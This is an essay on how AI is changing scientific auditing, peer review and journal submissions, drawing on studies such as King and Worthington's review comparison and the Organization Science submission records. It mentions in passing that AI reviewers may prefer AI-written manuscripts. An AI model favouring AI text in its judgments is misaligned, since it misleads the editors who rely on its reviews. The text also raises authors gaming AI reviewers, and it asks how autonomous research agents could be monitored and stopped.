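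According to the audit, 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstated the paper's conclusion. Random errors would go both ways, so the skew could reflect bias in the paper, but it could also come from the audit's method. The agents probed every assumption behind each headline, and many of their findings are doubts, such as a missing test of whether a difference was bigger than chance. Such doubts can only weaken a claim, so an audit of almost anyone might lean the same way. Running the same agents on work by economists who oppose wealth taxes would show how much of the 97% comes from the method.

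Kelkar thinks that AI audits could help science when people use them cooperatively, but that hostile audits will produce an endless exchange of papers and rebuttals. The British tax example supports this, because the authors could have corrected or defended the assumption before anyone else saw it if they had run the audit on their own draft.

### Twelve reviews in two days

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, usually a medical one, and combines their results. Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous reviews, has people screen thousands of abstracts and copy out data by hand. In *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), Mollick cites a study in which AI redid an entire issue of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years.

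Their system, otto-SR, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen articles and o3-mini-high to extract data. In screening tests, it kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the usual two human screeners, and was about as good at rejecting irrelevant ones. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people. In each Cochrane review, it typically found two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. The new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

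Mollick was more interested in what the system couldn't do. It could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. He says this accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a human expert still had to handle the awkward cases. He calls such a step a bottleneck because the weakest part of a process limits the whole. Bottlenecks result from the "jagged frontier", the unevenness of AI's abilities.

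The email example is weaker than Mollick's argument, because sending an email depends more on access than on intelligence, and a gap that accounts for under 1% of errors hardly seems to limit the process. His better point is that some bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. Even if AI speeds up the search for drugs, clinical trials still need patients and regulators still have to read the application. AI companies can fix a model's weakness quite suddenly, but they can't make a patient recover sooner or an author answer an email. Replication has the same kind of bottleneck, because new data take time to collect however quickly an agent can analyse them.

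### AI reviews against the best human ones

The figures on AI feedback in Mollick's 2024 essay concerned GPT-4. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested a much newer model against unusually good human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Experts in the field choose reviewers from other institutions. The service pays the reviewers well, asks them to read the whole paper and tells them that good work may lead to more reviewing. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

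Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed all 124 manuscripts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with a human one, with neither labelled. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The version with web search won 132 of 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

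Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style because an AI judge might simply prefer AI prose. The AI reviews still rated higher. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, also compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. They had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how helpful a review looked but not easily whether it was right. A separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts partly addresses this limitation. It found that about 5% of the claims in the no-tools AI reviews were wrong, compared with 16% of those in the human reviews.

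Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays criticisms that almost all the papers in the study were quantitative, that an AI had generated the criteria for judging reviews, and that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. These are good reasons not to extend the result to fields such as ethnography, but they don't explain why the human reviewers made three times as many factual errors. King and Worthington say that they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if AI reviewing became the norm. They also disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, although the result doesn't favour it, since its paid reviewers did worse than the AI.

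A study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* found the opposite. Human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT, the only AI tested. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors, who did not know which reviews were by humans, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria. The *BMJ Open* reviewers are unlikely to have been better than rapidPeer's, so differences in the model, the prompt or the measure of quality probably explain the conflicting results.

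AI reviews may continue to lack variety as models improve. Experts compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature*-group journals and, on average, scored GPT-5.2 above each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But two AI reviewers were about seven times as likely as two human reviewers to raise the same criticism. An editor who replaces three people with three models may therefore get better reviews but learn less from the second and third reviews.

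### AI writers facing AI reviewers

Mollick worried about a system in which AI both writes and reviews papers. Better reviews of individual papers do not resolve that worry, because reviewers also help editors reject papers. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers initially recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each initially recommended rejecting 2%, which would not help an editor with too many submissions. Newer models may be stricter, but King and Worthington did not test this, because rapidPeer's reviewers are asked not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal.

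They also did not test Mollick's claim that AI reviewers prefer papers written by AI. They cite research by Laurito and colleagues showing that AI models can prefer text by other AI models, but their own rewriting check shows only that style did not determine which of two reviews was preferred. If the preference extends to whole manuscripts, an author could raise a paper's chances by having a model rewrite it, without improving the research.

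Authors will also adapt to whatever checks journals introduce. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that acceptance rates will fall at first, as AI finds problems that people missed, and recover once authors use AI to build the expected tests into their work. This would be a gain if the tests were good, but a loss if authors merely revised until the AI reviewer found no more problems, much as p-hackers adjust an analysis until the result is significant. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish one review prompt for authors to use and keep a second one private, which would make this kind of gaming harder.

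### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a way out of the loop because a computer can check a proof written in Lean without relying on the judgment of a human or AI reviewer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). A journal could not have peer-reviewed that many manuscripts in a day.

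About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). For those 325 or so, a mathematician only has to confirm that the code states the right problem, because the computer checks the proof. The other 400 still need someone to follow the argument, though their share will probably shrink, given how quickly OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. Economists have no equivalent, because a computer can confirm that a regression gives the number in the table but not that the comparison behind it was fair.

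## Records from journals, and what Mollick and others propose

When a computer can't check a manuscript's argument, an editor has to guess from quick clues whether it deserves a reviewer's time. Clear writing used to be one of those clues because it took effort, but AI has made it easy to produce. Journals now have the records to examine what happened next.

### Cheap prose and career rewards

Suppose half of all submissions come from careful researchers, and 80% of careful researchers write clearly but only 20% of careless ones do. An editor reading a clearly written paper can then be 80% confident that its authors were careful. If everyone uses AI and every paper reads smoothly, that figure drops to 50%, the same as before the editor read the paper.

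AI also changes which papers are worth submitting. Universities hire and promote academics partly by counting their publications, and some business schools pay bonuses for papers in the right journals. If a publication is worth 200 days of work to an author and a paper takes 40 days to produce, the author gains from submitting it only when its chance of acceptance is above 20%. If AI cuts the work to four days, that threshold falls to 2%. Each submission still takes reviewers as much work as before, and the author does none of that work.

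So journals should be receiving more papers, including more weak ones, and the growth should be greatest where careers depend most on the number of papers published.

### The *Organization Science* records

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, looked for all of this at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal that they help edit. Their data cover 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, including the rejected papers that outsiders never see. Gartenberg is Mollick's colleague at Wharton, and the journal published Mollick's study of AI use by consultants. These ties are no reason to doubt the counts, but they mean the paper is not a fully independent check on his views.

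Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. The editors describe this as the rise since ChatGPT, but their earlier period includes the year after ChatGPT's release. If AI was already adding papers in 2023, the increase since its release is larger than 42%.

They used Pangram, a model trained to tell human from AI writing, to give each text a score from 0 to 1. They scored abstracts, then checked 230 full manuscripts and found that an abstract's score was a fair guide to the full manuscript's on average, though not for any single paper. In an independent test, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human. But Pangram detects only AI writing, so a paper would count as human if an agent did the whole analysis and a person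 wrote it up.

By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing. The outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release depended heavily on how much:

| AI score of the abstract | Under 15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Rejected without review | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

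Light use did no visible harm, while authors of the most AI-heavy papers got an invitation to revise about a quarter as often as authors who used little or no AI. (Some papers were still awaiting a decision, but leaving them out barely changes the gap.)

This only partly fits the costly-signal argument. If AI had made all papers look equally good, editors would have struggled to tell them apart. But the AI-heavy papers were harder to read, at least by Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that penalises long sentences and long words. The average score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Nearly everyone who reviewed the study questioned whether such formulas measure good writing, and by other measures the AI text was better, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specifics. The editors rejected the AI-heavy papers more often even after the analysis allowed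 for readability, so they were probably seeing weaknesses in the research too.

AI prose may therefore have become a sign of careless work. If 10% of careful authors and 40% of careless ones let AI write most of a paper, and the two groups are equally large, a recognisably AI-written paper has a 20% chance of being careful work. Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* already decline to review papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated, because they can no longer assume that the authors chose the claims and would defend them. They admit that this evidence is imperfect and don't see the commitment as a long-term solution.

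### What the records can't prove

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI, not organic growth, caused most of the rise in submissions, but their breakdown by AI score doesn't establish this. AI-assisted papers would account for all of the growth, whatever its cause, if researchers who would have submitted anyway had started writing with AI.

Their test of incentives is better evidence. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in a list of leading journals, which now numbers 24 and includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, presumably because they had begun to reward it. The editors matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had a similar record before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT came out, the responsive schools increased their submissions by about one paper a year more than the others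 did, and nearly all of the difference was in papers with AI scores above 15%. The effect shrinks by about a third when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded. The editors say the measure is noisy, since a school may have published more after 2005 because it was growing. But it is hard to explain why the extra papers were AI-assisted unless easier writing and the pressure to publish combined to produce them.

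The link between AI and rejection is weaker than it looks in the table. When the editors compared papers by the same author, those with more AI text were not significantly more likely to be rejected. The gap may therefore reflect who relies on AI, or which papers they use it for, rather than harm AI does to a paper. The editors reply that this makes little difference to a journal, which has to process the papers either way. That is fair, but the cause matters a lot to an author deciding whether to use AI.

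Mollick had hoped that AI would help good scientists who write poorly. There is little evidence of this in the records so far. Submissions from teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were rejected without review at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than those from other teams, after adjusting for AI use and readability, and using AI did not narrow the gap.

### Whether the system broke

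Over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* also contain some AI writing. The editors compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI-heavy reviews contained more about theory and less about data. This fits poorly with King and Worthington's experiment, in which they found AI reviews better than excellent human ones. But they used one strong model with detailed instructions, while the journal's reviewers used whatever tool they liked, often an older one, and perhaps in a hurry. The AI-heavy reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, probably because the editors discounted them.

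The publishing system has kept working at this journal, despite Mollick's prediction that it would break, because more people volunteered. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, and some deputy editors now handle over 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all the articles it publishes still score as human-written.

The danger is that such a system can fail quite suddenly. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in the journal *Management Science*, Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) use a standard result about queues. If a journal can process µ papers a month and receives λ, the average response time is proportional to

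1 / (µ − λ).

A journal that can handle 100 papers a month and receives 80 has room for 20 more. If submissions rise 19%, to 95, it has room for only five more, so the wait becomes four times as long. *Management Science* received 5,735 submissions in 2025, up 22% in one year.

Conferences have grown even faster. The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Some of that growth surely comes from AI's popularity as a subject. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Mollick's claim that AIs had "written" reviews was too strong in 2024, but it now describes that share of reviews at this conference.

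AI also seems to be increasing the number of preprints. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a study by Kusumegi and others of three large servers, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which found that researchers who adopted AI uploaded 36% more preprints than those who did not. Bhargava and colleagues, citing the same study, give a range of 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. The study's data end in June 2024, more than a year before Mollick first had an agent write a paper.

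### What scientists use ChatGPT for

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million research messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and related OpenAI tools. The average scientist used these tools about as much for reading and learning (28% of messages) as for writing and communication (27%), according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. The scientists also followed up on about a third of their requests, to clarify, check or revise what the AI had produced.

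That is more modest than Mollick's trials, in which an agent wrote a paper from four prompts. But messages are a poor measure of work, because one can fix a comma and another can start an agent on a nine-hour task.

OpenAI produced the study. Two of the authors work there and the third is a paid contractor. The participants had enrolled in a plan that gives academics free access, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. The study covered seven fields, none of them a social science. A program classified the messages and nobody read them, which protected privacy but meant that no one could check the classifications. In a survey, 251 participants estimated that AI made them nearly twice as fast. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a news report from China, one critic pointed out that people are bad at judging their own productivity. According to the same report, over a quarter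 of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

Google's researchers and their academic partners found something similar in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). More than 600 scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of demand for checking AI output, which supports Mollick's point about bottlenecks.

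### What Mollick asks of academics

In a 2024 essay in One Useful Thing, Mollick responds to all this mostly with questions. He asks what publishing and peer review should look like, how to deal with the flood of AI content, and how to encourage uses of AI that speed up research while discouraging bad ones. He asks which AI methods are acceptable and which risk bad science, bias or danger. He also asks what autonomous agents should be allowed to research, and how people can monitor them and stop them if necessary. He calls for a "crash effort" in which researchers from many fields study AI's effects and help shape its development, and warns that others will do this if academics don't.

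These are good questions, but the essay has no rule for tenure committees, no disclosure policy and no procedure for stopping an agent. Only asking questions was reasonable in May 2024, when few journals had measured anything. By late 2026, editors need rules they can apply, and existing rules conflict even within a single field. The *Journal of Finance* lets reviewers draft their reports with AI if they check the facts, while the publisher of the *Journal of Financial Economics* bars them from uploading any part of a manuscript.

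### Charging, capping and rejecting

The *Organization Science* editors suggest a submission fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once. In the earlier example, where AI had cut the work on a paper to four days, a fee worth ten days of work would raise the chance of acceptance needed to make submitting worthwhile from 2% to 7%. Authors who submit at a normal rate would pay little, though the editors worry about the fee's effect on researchers with little money and on those who produce a lot of good work. The editors would use AI detectors to flag papers for a closer look, but not to reject them automatically.

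They also want universities to base hiring and tenure decisions on reading candidates' papers rather than counting them. This is the only proposal here that addresses the cause of the flood of papers, but journals can't impose it. Many universities prefer counts because subjective judgments raise worries about fairness and lawsuits.

Munger, in *Peer Review 2027*, describes a plan that editors from political science, communication and sociology drew up after meeting in Florence. They compared possible futures by asking which would be stable if everyone acted in their own interest. A ban on authors using AI would not be stable. Plagiarism rules work because the copied text proves the offence, but AI use rarely leaves such proof, so a ban would reward people who ignored it. The editors would let authors use AI, keep humans in charge of reviewing, and give reviewers more money and prestige.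 They suggest trying submission fees, with exemptions. Munger also mentions hard caps on submissions, a stronger option that the group does not yet endorse.

By December 2026 Munger was less patient. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), he describes three recent requests to review papers he was sure were largely AI-written. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, but no author had fully done so, and no editor would act. Munger urges editors to reject badly written papers at once, without mentioning AI. He guesses this takes about a twentieth of the time of a full review. It requires the least effort of these ideas, and any editor could start today. But it would probably hurt authors writing in a second language most, and it will stop working once AI writes well.

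### Putting AI inside the review

Bhargava and colleagues propose that the journal run its own AI review of every submission, without letting the AI recommend acceptance or rejection. The submitting authors could then withdraw the paper or write a short reply, but not change the manuscript. Human reviewers would receive the paper, the AI review and the reply. Many reviewers use AI privately anyway, and under this proposal the journal would at least know what was in the AI review they received.

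The proposal rests on a mathematical model, not a trial. Each reviewer estimates a paper's quality with some random error, and averaging several reviewers reduces the error. If reviewers give the AI's opinion a weight ω, the variance of the final estimate is

ω²A + (1 − ω)²B,

where A is the variance of the AI's error and B the variance of the human average. Adding reviewers reduces B but not A, because everyone has seen the same AI review.

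In the paper's basic example, three human reviewers without AI have an error variance of 0.476. Two reviewers who share the same total time and give a rather poor AI a weight of 0.2 do slightly better, at 0.463. The paper attributes the gain partly to having fewer reviewers with more time each. But if all three reviewers stay and the other numbers are unchanged, the variance falls to 0.385. So the AI's extra opinion produces the whole gain, and dropping a reviewer removes most of it.

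The result also depends on how much people trust the AI. In that example, two reviewers with AI beat three without it only if ω is between about 0.15 and 0.31. At 0.5 they do much worse. The model also leaves out any systematic bias in the AI, such as a preference for AI prose. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge the risk that reviewers will defer to the AI, and suggest hiding its review from a random group of reviewers to measure the effect. The Alignment journal, now in development, plans a simpler safeguard, which is to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own.

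King and Worthington would reduce the human role further. Turner summarises their plan, which uses public and private review prompts. Authors would submit their final AI review from the public prompt with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would add the private review, call in human reviewers for hard cases and make the decision. Bhargava and colleagues lean towards denying authors access to the journal's AI before submission, to limit gaming.

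*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even an AI check that only informs reviewers will change what authors do. If the tool rewards robustness tests, authors will run more of them and spend less time on theory or exploratory work. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) would leave verifying the data and analysis to machines, while humans would read only a short brief and decide whether the work was worth doing. That deals with the lost signal directly, since nobody would judge the prose of a full paper any more.

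Each of the four main proposals moves work or risk onto someone. Junior scholars are especially vulnerable because they do much of the unpaid reviewing, as Verma points out, and have the fewest publications to fall back on. The burdens described below are partly inferred, since no journal has reported a trial of any of these proposals.

| Proposal | Mollick's question it addresses | Cost to authors | Cost to reviewers and editors | Cost to junior scholars |
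|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartenberg and colleagues: rising fees, tenure based on reading | How to handle the flood | Fees, highest for the prolific | Committees must read the papers | Less certainty about what earns tenure |
| Munger: AI for authors, humans for reviews | What review should be, and which uses are acceptable | Fees, perhaps caps later | More hours per review | A share of the extra reviewing |
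| Bhargava and colleagues: journal's AI reviews first | What review should be | A written reply before human review | Risk of deferring to the AI | Less practice at technical checks |
| King and Worthington: authors submit an AI review | What review should be, and how to encourage good uses | Repeated revision and a letter | Editors carry more of the decision | Fewer chances to learn by reviewing |

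Munger's plan and the Bhargava workflow could be combined if the AI report arrived after the human one. Submission fees would help with either, because better reviewing does not discourage people from submitting a paper that took four days to write and has a 2% chance of acceptance.

None of the four specifies what an autonomous agent may research or who can stop it. Journals are badly placed to decide this because they see a project only when it is finished. Universities, funders, laboratories and the companies that run the models should decide earlier. Mollick also warned that others would do the work of the crash effort if academics didn't, and this has partly happened. OpenAI and Google have both published studies of what scientists ask their models, and academics who want to check the findings depend on the companies for the records.
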